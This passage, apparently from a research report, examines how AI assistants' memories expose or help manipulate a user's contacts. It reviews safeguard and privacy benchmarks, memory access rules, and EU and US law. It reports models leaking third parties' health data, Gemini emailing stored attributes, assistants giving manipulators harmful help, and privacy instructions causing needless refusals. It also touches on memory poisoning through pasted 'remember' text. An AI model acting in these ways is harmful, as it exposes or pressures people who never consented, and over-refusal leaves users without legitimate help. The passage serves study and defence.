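The same researchers built a safeguard that follows the whole conversation, which Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, tested on 1,000 scripted conversations of five turns. A model labels signs of manipulation at each turn $t$, and the system combines them into a risk score $r_t$. It then updates a running total:

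$$c_t = \max(0,\ 0.85\,c_{t-1} + r_t)$$

The system stops helping if a single turn scores at least 5, if the total reaches 6, or if it detects certain severe patterns, such as preparing someone for financial exploitation. If a user makes three requests that each score 3, no single request is serious enough to stop it, but the total rises from 3 to 5.55 and then to about 7.7, so the system stops helping at the third.

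Across eight models, the average share of manipulators' conversations in which the model gave harmful help was:

| Safeguard | Harmful help |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| A general safety instruction | 53% |
| Checks on both the requests and the replies | 0% |

An AI judge found no harmful help in any of the 4,000 conversations behind the last figure. But in the main test, the system received labels identifying each user as a manipulator or a possible victim, and it skipped the checks for victims. A real assistant wouldn't have these labels, and a manipulator could pose as a victim. The users' lines also came from a script, so nobody tried new wording after a refusal.

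Ana's loan request could pass these checks because she hasn't asked for anything manipulative. She might write only "Help me ask Ben for £2,000", and the model might bring up Carla unprompted. The assistant therefore also needs a rule for using the profile. A reasonable rule would let it use information about health, grief and family illness to change a plan for Ben's benefit, but never as a reason for him to agree to something.

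A developer could enforce this rule by withholding those entries when the model drafts a request. But the model might then ask Ben for help with moving house on the day of Carla's operation. It would be better to have a separate step read the entries and return only "wait a week" or "no objection". Even this could help Ana manipulate Ben if the step picked the day he was most likely to give in, so it should check only whether a request would burden him.

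The assistant could also check the finished draft for pressure. However, in experiments by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A filter that counts suspicious phrases could therefore miss the one sentence that works on Ben. "I need to know I can count on you" is an ordinary thing to say to a friend, and it becomes pressure only because of what the sender knows about Ben's sister.

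No filter can stop Ana from adding that sentence herself or pasting Ben's messages into a different chatbot. A safeguard can at most keep the assistant from suggesting the sentence, and perhaps have it ask Ana whether she would be comfortable telling Ben why she mentioned Carla.

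## Keeping one person's information out of other conversations

An assistant can write considerately to one person and still reveal that person's health information to somebody else. Suppose Ana and Ben work for the same company, and their manager asks Ana to organise a team dinner. Ana asks her assistant for a message to the manager about the plans, and it drafts: "Could we skip the wine tasting? Ben is on new tablets and can't drink." The message is kind and probably accurate, but it tells Ben's employer about his health.

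### Five parts of an information flow

The draft is a problem even though Ben's tablets were never a secret from Ana. Under *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes between them. Changing only some of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

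| Part | Ben's message to Ana | Ana's message to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ben | Ben |
| Sender | Ben | Ana |
| Recipient | A friend | Someone with power over his career |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Terms of transmission | He explains why he can't have wine and trusts her to be discreet | She plans an event, and he doesn't know what she has written |

The theory also permits some flows that a strict secrecy rule would forbid. If Ben collapsed at the dinner, Ana should tell the paramedics about the tablets even without his permission. If Ben had asked her to explain things to the manager, the draft would also be acceptable, because the terms would be different.

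Contextual integrity helps a developer ask the right questions, but somebody still has to decide what the norms are. Friends disagree about them, and some people in Ben's position would be grateful for the explanation. The terms on which someone shares information are especially hard for software to determine because people rarely state them. Ben didn't write "don't tell anyone at work", since he would expect a friend to know that.

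*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study of people who had told assistants about their disabilities, points out that memory made something they said once, for one purpose, available in every later conversation. Seven participants welcomed this because they no longer had to repeat themselves. One was pleased that an assistant remembered their weight when they discussed doses of medicine. But the information also turned up in places where participants hadn't shared it. They at least got some convenience in return, but when an assistant remembers Ben's tablets, Ana gets most of the convenience.

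### Facts that an assistant states outright

The simplest test is to give a model a memory full of personal facts, have it write to different people, and check what it tells each of them. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten invented users, each with about 147 facts. A model writes around 46 messages for each user, to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer.

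GPT-5 decided which facts each recipient needed and which ones the message should leave out. It answered as three kinds of people: one who guards their privacy closely, one who is pragmatic about it and one who doesn't worry about it. The researchers kept a label only if all three agreed every time. On average, about 7 facts belonged in a message and 84 did not, and the researchers didn't score the remaining third or so. The test therefore covers only clear violations. These are the results for four of the eight models:

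| Model | Facts revealed to a wrong recipient at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column shows a worst case. Each model wrote every message five times, and a fact counted as revealed if it appeared in a message where it didn't belong on any attempt. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts after one message, 9.6% after 40 messages, and 25.1% when it wrote each message five times. A running count can only go up, so the increase doesn't mean that GPT-5 became more careless. The count still makes sense for Ben, because a single message mentioning the tablets would be enough for his manager to find out about them.

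The models often chose the right topic but shared too much about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but it also revealed 14.3% of those it should have withheld. In another example, a message to an emergency room mentioned a $3,500 bonus that the user's employer was holding back. An assistant could make the same mistake with the team dinner, because Ana's message has to cover what people eat and drink, and the reason Ben isn't drinking is closely related.

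When Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of useful facts in memory the same but added more that GPT-5 should withhold, its violations rose steadily. A profile of every friend and colleague would add many such facts to Ana's store.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones behave. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same test to show that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it include stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer who trains a model to write thoughtful suggestions should therefore retest its privacy afterwards.

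Commercial assistants can also send stored facts to real inboxes. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five products in June and July 2026, using accounts for invented people with 83 personal attributes each. Only Gemini would send emails by itself in their experiments, so the email results cover only Gemini. It sent 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) to an outside recipient at least once, although none of them appeared in the current conversation. The attributes it sent included a home address, the names of relatives and treatment after a miscarriage. The overall leakage rate was 31.9%.

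The demonstration shows that Gemini's safeguards failed to keep most of the attributes out of an email. It doesn't show how often Gemini leaks information in everyday use. The researchers assumed that adversarial or accidental prompts would trigger the leaks, and compared this to attacks that hide instructions in harmless-looking content.

To fill the memories, the researchers pasted in text such as emails and notes that contained words like "remember", then asked for help with it. Copilot stored 65.1% of the attributes this way, compared with 39.8% after ordinary conversations without such words. Ben could write "Remember I'm off the wine", and if Ana pastes his message into a chatbot, it may save the fact as if she had asked it to. The pasted text in the audit was always about the account holder, so it is unclear whether these products would store Ben's information as readily.

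### Facts that the recipient can work out

A message can reveal Ben's medication without mentioning it. If Ana's assistant writes, "Could Ben's meal come without wine, and could we start after dark?", the manager may guess that he is ill, religious or both. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak with five current models.

Each model received an invented user's memories, three of which pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. It then answered a routine request, such as one about a hotel booking or a company dinner. The researchers scored only cases where the model could do the task without accommodating the attribute. A second model read the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted how often the second model named the same attribute when the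 memories contained no sign of it.

They ran the test with and without an instruction not to overshare sensitive information:

| Model | Stated, no instruction | Inferred, no instruction | Stated, with instruction | Inferred, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
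| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the instruction, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but the second model could still infer it in roughly a sixth to a quarter of cases. The clues were usually attempts to help, such as requests for a hotel fridge for medicine, a meal with less salt, or a journey that ended before sundown on Friday.

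As in CIMemories, one bad reply out of five was enough to count. The second model was also looking for secrets, which a busy manager probably isn't. On the other hand, the manager knows Ben and could connect the message with his recent absences. The test also counts only correct guesses, but Ben could suffer just as much if his manager wrongly decided he had a drinking problem.

Removing the name of a condition from the memories didn't help. Under the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 25.2% with the original records and 25.3% when the records left out the name but kept the details. Deleting "depression" from Ben's profile would do little if the profile still described his tablets and appointments. More reasoning by the model made no consistent difference either.

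An assistant can sometimes reword a request to meet a person's need without exposing them. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether a hotel room has a fridge, without mentioning medicine. Ana's assistant could ask the restaurant for good soft drinks for the whole table, so that the request doesn't single out Ben.

The assistant may also infer private information that nobody told it. Suppose Ben tells Ana that he is busy on Thursdays at ten. A month later he asks her for a lift to Mill Lane, and a newsletter in her inbox lists a support group at a clinic there on Thursdays at ten. None of these messages states that Ben attends the group, but an assistant with all three in its memory could conclude that he does. If Ana then asks it to tell the manager that Ben will miss a meeting, it might give the group as his reason.

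*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a test built from 288 invented cases. In each case, the clues to a sensitive fact about the user are spread across four or five sessions, and no single session reveals it. The assistant then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require the fact. A case counts as a disclosure if at least two of three answers link the user to the service, the place and the date.

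A small open model disclosed the fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, and in 22.9% when it read the full history. Some of the memory systems seem safer partly because they leave out information. The system with the lowest disclosure rate supplied all three details in only 60.2% of trials. The model also completed the task in at most about a fifth of cases, so a stronger model could behave quite differently.

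MemJoin shows that much of the risk comes from details that connect separate records. In 207 cases, the researchers left the service, place and date visible but replaced the names and codes that connected the records. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. A filter that checks each of Ben's messages for sensitive words would miss this risk, because a time, a street and a newsletter are harmless until something connects them.

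### Whose information the tests protect

All four tests score leaks of the user's own information. InferPriv even prompts the second model to distinguish the writer from relatives and other people. An assistant that revealed Ben's illness in a message from Ana could therefore get a perfect privacy score.

IDP-Bench, by Hussain and colleagues, is the exception. It covers interdependent privacy and adds a field to contextual integrity for the other people the information is about. If Ana told the manager that Ben had been looking after his sister Carla since she left hospital, Ben would be the main subject and Carla a secondary one.

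The researchers used 97 invented situations involving group photos, meeting notes, shared calendars and the like. They asked eight models to identify the parts of each information flow, say whether the information belonged to several people, and judge whether sharing it would be appropriate. Six models recognised shared information more than 90% of the time. Naming the secondary subjects was harder, with the best model right about 80% of the time and the other seven below 74%.

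The two largest Qwen models correctly judged whether sharing was appropriate in 91% to 96% of cases, but they were much worse at naming the secondary subjects. An assistant with this weakness might correctly judge that it shouldn't forward Ben's message, but then remove only Ben's details and leave Carla's in.

The judgement scores are less impressive than they look because the right answer was always "no". A model that objected to every message would get full marks but be useless to Ana. The models are also old open ones from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and current models probably do better. The test also only asks questions and doesn't give the models anything to send. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers to privacy questions did not reliably predict what a model did when carrying out a task.

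A developer could adapt all five tests to cover partners:

| Test | Whose information it covers | What a version for partners would need |
|---|---|---|
| CIMemories | The user's | Facts about the user's contacts, with a label for every recipient |
| FORGETMENOT | The user's | Pasted messages written by and about other people |
| InferPriv | The user's | A second model that guesses facts about anyone in the reply |
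| MemJoin | The user's | Clues about a partner, spread across the user's conversations |
| IDP-Bench | Everyone's | Messages to write, including some that should mention the partner |

### Privacy instructions and filters

The easiest protection to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "Share only what the recipient needs." In InferPriv, this greatly reduced outright statements of private information, while the share of replies that met the user's needs fell by no more than about two points. In CIMemories, stricter wording made GPT-5 reveal less but also leave out more of the necessary facts. Mireshghallah and colleagues concluded that the wording mainly made the model say less about everything.

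The study of shared virtual rooms by Al-Ratrout and colleagues comes closer to Ben's situation, because one person asks the agent about another. Each invented person had eight traits, four that had come up in the conversation and four that were only in the person's profile. Some traits concerned diet and alcohol, so the agent could easily have had a fact much like Ben's.

Giving the agent both profiles improved its answers about the other person, but it also made the agent reveal traits that person had never mentioned. One model did this in 45.3% of its answers. A privacy instruction reduced these disclosures, but the strictest version also made the agent refuse questions whose answers everyone in the room had already heard. If Ben had said over lunch that he was vegetarian, an assistant with that instruction might refuse to tell the manager which meal to order for him.

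Yang and colleagues compared a privacy instruction with four other protections. These are the results for A-Mem, the memory system with the highest disclosure rate:

| Protection | Disclosure before | Disclosure after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction | 13.9% | 13.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Mask personal details in the memories | 13.9% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 5.2% |
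| Remove the names and codes that link records | 13.9% | 5.6% | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| Retrieve only one record | 13.9% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 13.2% |
| Check the finished answer with a second model | 13.9% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 27.8% |

The instruction had almost no effect here, though it roughly halved disclosure with another memory system, MemGPT. Masking stopped the disclosures but removed most of the details the model needed. After the links were removed, the model refused twice as many requests and was less helpful on tasks that depended on the content of the memories, although the loss looks small in the table.

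The comparison overstates the benefit of checking the finished answer, the method that appears to do best. Some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information, so deleting that information raised the score. Completion did not improve on the other tasks. The second model also received a description of what each task allowed, which a real assistant would have to infer. A check before sending still suits a suggestion assistant well, because Ana already expects to see a draft before anything is sent.

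### Controlling which memories the model can read

An instruction to keep information private works only if the model follows it after reading the information. The alternative is to keep the information from reaching the model. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys ways to protect data from AI agents and recommends labels that travel with each piece of information and restrict where it may go. It finds that only this approach covers both leaks pieced together from several sources and leaks that build up over time.

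Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, applies the idea to a personal assistant. The system labels each memory with its audience, the people who were present when it was recorded. If $A$ is that audience and $V$ is everyone who can see the current conversation, the model may read the memory only if

$$V \subseteq A$$

In words, everyone present now must already belong to the memory's audience. If the system combines several memories into one summary, only people who belong to all their audiences may see it. For Ana's team, the rule gives these results:

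| Memory | Audience | Ana and Ben talking | Ana and the manager talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben takes new tablets | Ana, Ben | Allowed | Blocked |
| The team dinner is on Friday | Ana, Ben, the manager | Allowed | Allowed |
| A summary of both | Ana, Ben | Allowed | Blocked |

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 invented histories of conversations between several people. The system assembled 200,000 contexts, the texts that the model reads, and none contained a forbidden memory. When the system searched by relevance alone, 82% of the contexts contained at least one. The rule should exclude every forbidden memory, so the test mainly confirms that the software applied it correctly. The rule still depends on the system identifying everyone correctly, and it would fail if somebody else were using the manager's account.

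The rule didn't make the permitted memories harder to find. The share of relevant memories among the first five results was 30 percentage points higher than with unrestricted search, where facts about other people could take some of those five places.

In practice, however, the rule would block the message to the paramedics until someone granted an exception. It would also treat everything the manager had already heard as suitable for any later conversation with the manager. If Ben joked about his hangover at a party where the manager was present, the assistant could mention it to the manager in a message about Ben's promotion. Liu leaves such differences in setting outside the rule's scope.

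The audience for a fact can also exclude the person it concerns. When Ben told Ana that Carla was out of hospital, the audience was Ana and Ben, so the assistant could discuss Carla's health with Ben but couldn't use the fact in a conversation with Carla. That may be right if Carla doesn't know that Ben told Ana, but it gives her no say over news about herself.

The rule would be harder to apply to smart glasses, because they have to recognise whoever is at the table. If the system can't identify someone, it allows only public memories, so Ana would lose the warning about wine as soon as a stranger sat down. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether separating users' memories works in shared spoken conversation, where people rarely say that something is private.

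*EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user sort contacts into levels of trust and information into categories, then decide which levels may receive which categories. Ana could let close friends hear about health but restrict the manager to work matters. A list of exceptions can give one person access to a particular fact, and a second list, which takes priority, can deny it. A model also adds people to these lists. It may give Carla access to a fact about an event she was part of, which the audience rule wouldn't do, and may exclude the manager if Ben wrote "don't tell work".

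This is closer to how people handle each other's news, but it depends more on the model's judgement. With EP-Mem, the share of correct decisions about who may receive a fact rose from 22% to 68%, so almost a third were still wrong. The score for leaked information fell from 0.738 to 0.180. The researchers argue that these permissions "should be, and can only be, defined by the user". That makes sense for Ana's own secrets, but it also lets her decide who may learn Ben's.

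*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system of the same name for many people who share one set of AI agents, as colleagues might. A model labels each memory "public" or "private". Every user's agents can retrieve public memories, such as a team deadline, while private ones are available only to the user who owns them. The model chose the right label 96.0% of the time in a test with 672 invented interactions. If it mistakenly labelled the memory about Ben's tablets "public", the whole company could retrieve it.

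SpeakerMem-R1 gives ownership of an entry to the person it describes, while AIM gives it to the user whose conversation produced it. If Ana mentions Ben's tablets to an agent that uses AIM, the private memory belongs to Ana. Ben can't retrieve it with his own account, and only Ana can change or delete it.

AIM's rule also checks who is asking, not who will read the result. When Ana asks for a message to the manager, the model may therefore read all her private memories, including the one about the tablets. The audience rule has the same gap if the developer treats the drafting session as a private conversation. To protect Ben, the system has to count the manager as present as soon as Ana names the recipient.

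| | Audience-bound memory | EP-Mem | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides access | Who was present | The user's settings and a model's judgement | A model's label |
| Can the model use Ben's tablets in a draft to the manager? | No, if the manager counts as present | Only if Ana's settings allow it | Yes, if Ana asks for the draft |
| Can the model use them when only Ana will see the answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

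### Why Ana's assistant can still profile Ben

The last row of that table is the same for all three systems because each one hides information only from people other than the user. In Liu's system, the user belongs to the audience of every memory. When Ana is alone with her assistant, $V$ contains only Ana, so the condition is always true. She can ask "What is Ben like?" and the model may read everything he has told her.

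The rules don't prevent inferences either. If the model guesses Ben's religion from the fast and the tablets, Ana and Ben can both see the guess because they can both see the facts behind it. The system would keep it from the manager but show it to Ana, even though Ben never told her his religion. Keeping the whole store on Ana's phone wouldn't change this.

Some of these protections require more information about Ben. EP-Mem can restrict his health news only after a model has read his messages and classified them as health news. It also needs a record of how close Ana is to each of her contacts. A developer could reduce what the system holds by keeping only entries that help with a specific task, not storing sensitive guesses, and giving each entry an expiry date. These limits apply when the assistant saves an entry, before any rules about who may read it.

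Contextual integrity also applies when Ana connects her messages to an assistant. Ben is the subject, Ana is the sender, and the assistant and perhaps the company behind it are the recipients. The information concerns Ben's health. He agreed to tell a friend who might forget, but the terms now include lasting storage and instant search. None of the three rules covers this flow, because none treats Ana's own assistant as a recipient.

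## Deciding what the law requires when the partner has not agreed

Two bodies of law apply to a profile of Ben. Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about people, however they got it. Interception law limits listening to conversations and reading messages in transit. In Europe and Australia, the main questions come under data protection law, while most American lawsuits over AI assistants rely on interception law.

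Suppose first that Ana and Ben live in the EU or the UK. The UK kept the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when it left the EU and has amended it since, but the articles discussed here have the same numbers in both versions. UK courts don't have to follow rulings that the EU's Court of Justice has made since 2021, though they may take them into account.

### Who is responsible, Ana or the provider?

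Article 2 exempts a "purely personal or household activity" from the GDPR, and the law's introductory notes give private correspondence as an example. Ana can therefore reread Ben's messages and make notes about him, and she can most likely have an assistant do the same.

The Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a web page, because anyone on the internet could read the page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. So Ana could lose the exemption if she published part of Ben's profile, and perhaps if she wore recording glasses in public. She would probably lose it for the message to her manager too, because an exempt activity must have no connection with work or business.

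The exemption doesn't cover Ana's provider, because under the same introductory notes the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing. The provider's duties to Ben depend on whether it is a *controller*, which decides why and how to process the data, or a *processor*, which follows someone else's instructions. A company that only stores Ana's notes looks like a processor, but one that decides which facts to extract from Ben's messages, how long to keep them and whether to train on them is making a controller's decisions.

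*Jehovan todistajat* (2018), a case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, closely resembles Ben's situation. Members made notes about the people they visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances, without telling them. The Court held that this was not a household activity. It also held that the religious community could share responsibility for the notes without having access to them, because it had organised and encouraged the preaching. So a provider may be responsible for profiles that it has encrypted and can't read. If the software runs entirely on Ana's phone and sends nothing back, the provider has a better argument that it processes nothing. The Court does not seem to have ruled on an AI profile of a user's friend.

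### Is a guess about Ben personal data?

An assistant's inference about Ben, the user's conversation partner, is almost certainly his personal data under the GDPR. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that the definition of personal data in Article 4 includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. The entry "has depression" under Ben's name is therefore personal data about him even if he doesn't have depression. The right to have inaccurate personal data corrected would be useless if only true statements counted as personal data.

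In an earlier case, *YS* (2014), the Court decided that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. A provider might argue that a model's reasoning about Ben is similarly not personal data, but that argument is weak for the conclusion the model saves in his profile.

### What allows the provider to use Ben's data without his consent?

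A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Ana can't consent for Ben, and her contract with the provider doesn't help, because the contract basis covers only agreements with the person the data describes. That leaves *legitimate interests*, which requires the provider to show that:

1. it, or somebody else such as Ana, has a lawful interest in the processing;
2. the processing is necessary for that interest;
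3. Ben's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

The first condition is easy to meet. In *KNLTB* (2024), a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave a conversational agent that assists users as a possible example of a legitimate interest in its December 2024 opinion on AI models.

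Necessity is harder to show, because the provider has to consider less intrusive ways to get the same result. For a dinner invitation, the assistant could search Ana's messages when she asks for help, without keeping a profile of Ben all year. The provider would also have little evidence that the profile improves the suggestions Ana gets, since the published tests barely measure this.

The third condition depends partly on what Ben could reasonably expect. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court found that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it to use their data to personalise advertisements without their consent. Ben has even less reason to expect profiling, since he doesn't use the service that profiles him. But using his data to improve a dinner invitation is less intrusive than using it for advertising. There is probably a good case for allowing an assistant to read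 the thread, draft one reply and keep nothing. The case for keeping a lasting profile is weaker. Both assessments are predictions until a court or regulator decides.

### What about his health and religion?

Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, sexuality, political opinions and some other sensitive matters unless a further condition applies. The conditions include explicit consent, which has to come from Ben, but not legitimate interests. Another condition covers information that a person has clearly made public, but a message to one friend doesn't qualify.

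"Still on the new tablets" is very likely health data. In *Lindqvist*, the Court treated a mention of a colleague's injured foot as health data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it did the same for orders of pharmacy medicines, even if the medicines needed no prescription and might have been for someone other than the buyer.

Article 9 can also cover inferences. *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put the names of officials' partners online. The Court held that Article 9 applied because the names could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. It added in *Meta Platforms* that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. A provider therefore can't defend the entry "is Muslim" by saying the model guessed wrong. The ICO gives the example of a teaching system whose data could be used to infer a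 student's religious views, and advises developers to have a separate Article 9 condition for such processing.

Taken literally, these rules would also make it difficult to run an ordinary email service, since any provider stores messages about people's medication. The Court softened the prohibition for search engines in *GC and Others* (2019), where it expected them to act only after somebody asked them to remove a link. It was stricter in *Russmedia* (2025), a case about a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. The Court required an online marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent.

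An assistant's provider would prefer the search-engine rule, but its model reads Ben's messages and writes statements about them, so the provider can hardly argue that it cannot notice health data. Its best reply is that Ana's profile of Ben is private, whereas the advertisement was public. Neither ruling settles the matter. The cautious course is to block sensitive entries before the assistant saves them, but then it would forget the tablets and suggest wine again.

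### Does the provider have to tell him?

Article 14 applies when an organisation gets personal data from someone other than the person it describes. If the provider is a controller, it must tell Ben who it is, what it is doing and why, where the data came from and what rights he has, normally within a month. In *Másdi* (2024), a case about Covid immunity certificates, the Court held that Article 14 also covers data that an organisation generates itself from such information. It therefore covers the guesses in Ben's profile as well as the facts.

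The duty has exceptions, including one for cases where telling people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Even then, the provider must protect those people's interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information. The provider usually has Ben's email address or phone number, so it can contact him, though a provider with millions of users could argue that it can't contact everyone in their mailboxes. A notice to Ben would also reveal that Ana uses the assistant, which is the more awkward problem.

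In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board recommended that companies find a way to inform people who use someone else's device or are accidentally recorded by it. The guidelines influence regulators but do not bind courts. They concern people speaking near a device, not people whose old messages are in a friend's inbox.

For smart glasses, the notice may have to come sooner. In December 2025, the Court ruled on body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm. It held that the footage is collected directly from the person filmed, so Article 13 applies and the person must get the most important information at the time of filming. By the same reasoning, a company that receives Ben's voice and face from Ana's glasses could have to notify him when the glasses record him.

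### May he see, correct or delete the profile?

Ben can ask a controller for a copy of the data about him and for its source (Article 15). He can have mistakes corrected (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, have the data deleted (Article 17). If the provider relies on legitimate interests, he can also object for reasons specific to his situation (Article 21). The provider must then stop processing his data unless it has compelling reasons that override his. Making Ana's dinner easier to plan is unlikely to qualify. If the objection succeeds, he can have the data deleted.

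These rights are settled law, but Ben would struggle to use them. He first has to suspect that the profile exists and guess which company holds it. The company then has to work out which of its users' entries about a "Ben" describe him. Article 15 also protects other people's rights, and a full copy could expose Ana's private questions, so the provider might give Ben the entry about the tablets but withhold the conversation in which Ana asked whether he seemed depressed. As long as the household exemption covers Ana, he can't use any of these rights against her.

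### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Its AI part, which became law in July 2026, postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*) but did not change Ben's rights under the GDPR.

The part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Cornelißen, the European Parliament expects to set its own position in February 2027, and the institutions still have to agree on a text.

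The Council's version adds an article that would let companies rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI system. Cornelißen points out that companies often use this basis for training already, though its legality is disputed. Because the article covers operation as well as development, it could help a provider justify reading Ben's messages. noyb's *AI* (2026) objects that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI". But a legal basis under Article 6 does not lift the prohibition in Article 9, so the provider would still need a separate condition to process the information about the tablets.

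Two other ideas would have weakened Ben's position, but neither is in the Council's text. One was the Commission's proposal to treat information as personal only for organisations that could realistically identify the person, which Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, links to the Court's ruling in *SRB* (2025). Under that definition, a provider might have argued that a profile stored under a random code was not personal data for that provider. The Council had deleted this change and two more of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms by May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the October position keeps the existing definition.

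The other idea appeared in a draft that leaked in November 2025, but the Commission left it out of its formal proposal. Inside Privacy reports that the draft would have limited the definition of health data to information that directly reveals someone's state of health. Ben's refusal of wine might then have lost its special protection.

### Europe's rule on confidential messages

The EU also has an interception rule in the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which requires member states to prohibit outsiders from intercepting or storing communications without the consent of "the users concerned". The plural suggests that one user's consent is not enough, since a conversation has at least two users.

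In 2017 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation. *An Assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Parliament, recommended that companies should generally need consent from both the sender and the recipient before analysing an email. It argued that merely contacting someone is not consent. It also called for protection for people who are only mentioned in an email, as Carla is.

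They were open to a narrow household exception for processing that a user specifically requests, as long as it doesn't disproportionately affect other people's rights or allow further uses. Ana could use such an exception to have the assistant summarise one of Ben's emails, but a profile that the assistant builds in the background would be hard to justify under it. These recommendations are scholars' opinion and never became law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed regulation, so the 2002 directive still applies.

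### Whose permission counts in the United States

Suppose Ana and Ben live in the United States, which has no general federal data protection law. The federal Wiretap Act allows interception if one party to the communication has consented beforehand. Ana is a party, so her permission is normally enough, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy.

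States can be stricter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* lists nine that require everyone's consent: California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Texas, New York and Washington, DC are among the places that require only one person's consent.

Most of the lawsuits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that Section 631 of the Act prohibits unauthorised interception of communications in transit, and Section 632 prohibits recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent. Section 632 also applies to people who record their own conversations. If Ana's glasses recorded a private dinner in California, she could herself be liable to Ben, whereas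 in Europe the household exemption might well protect her. CIPA lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, which helps explain why there are so many cases.

### Intercepting a message and reading a stored one

Interception means obtaining a message in transit. Once Ben's email has reached Ana's inbox, the main federal law is the Stored Communications Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to messages stored by a communications service. Ana can authorise access to her own mailbox, so this law gives Ben very little protection from her assistant.

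| What Ana's assistant does | Federal law | California |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses Ben's email before it arrives | Ana's consent is normally enough | Ben probably has to consent too |
| Searches email already in her inbox | Ana can authorise it | Probably outside the interception rules |
| Records a private conversation at dinner | Ana's consent is normally enough | Ben has to consent too |

The distinction has odd results. An assistant can build the same profile from the same sentence about tablets, yet face a lawsuit only if it reads the email before it is stored, even by a second. The distinction also favours assistants that read stored messages, which can learn the most about Ben because they have years of his messages to draw on.

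### The Gmail cases

The main American precedents on people in Ben's position come from lawsuits over Google's scanning of email for advertising. Most are rulings on motions to dismiss, in which a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the case can go ahead. Such a ruling does not establish that the company broke the law.

In a 2013 order in *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation*, Judge Lucy Koh of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered claims by Gmail users and by people who had only written to them. Google relied on an exception for what email providers do in the ordinary course of business. Koh read the exception narrowly, as covering interception that helps to deliver email or is incidental to delivering it. According to the complaint, Google was building user profiles and targeting advertisements, and Koh found that neither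 was related to delivery.

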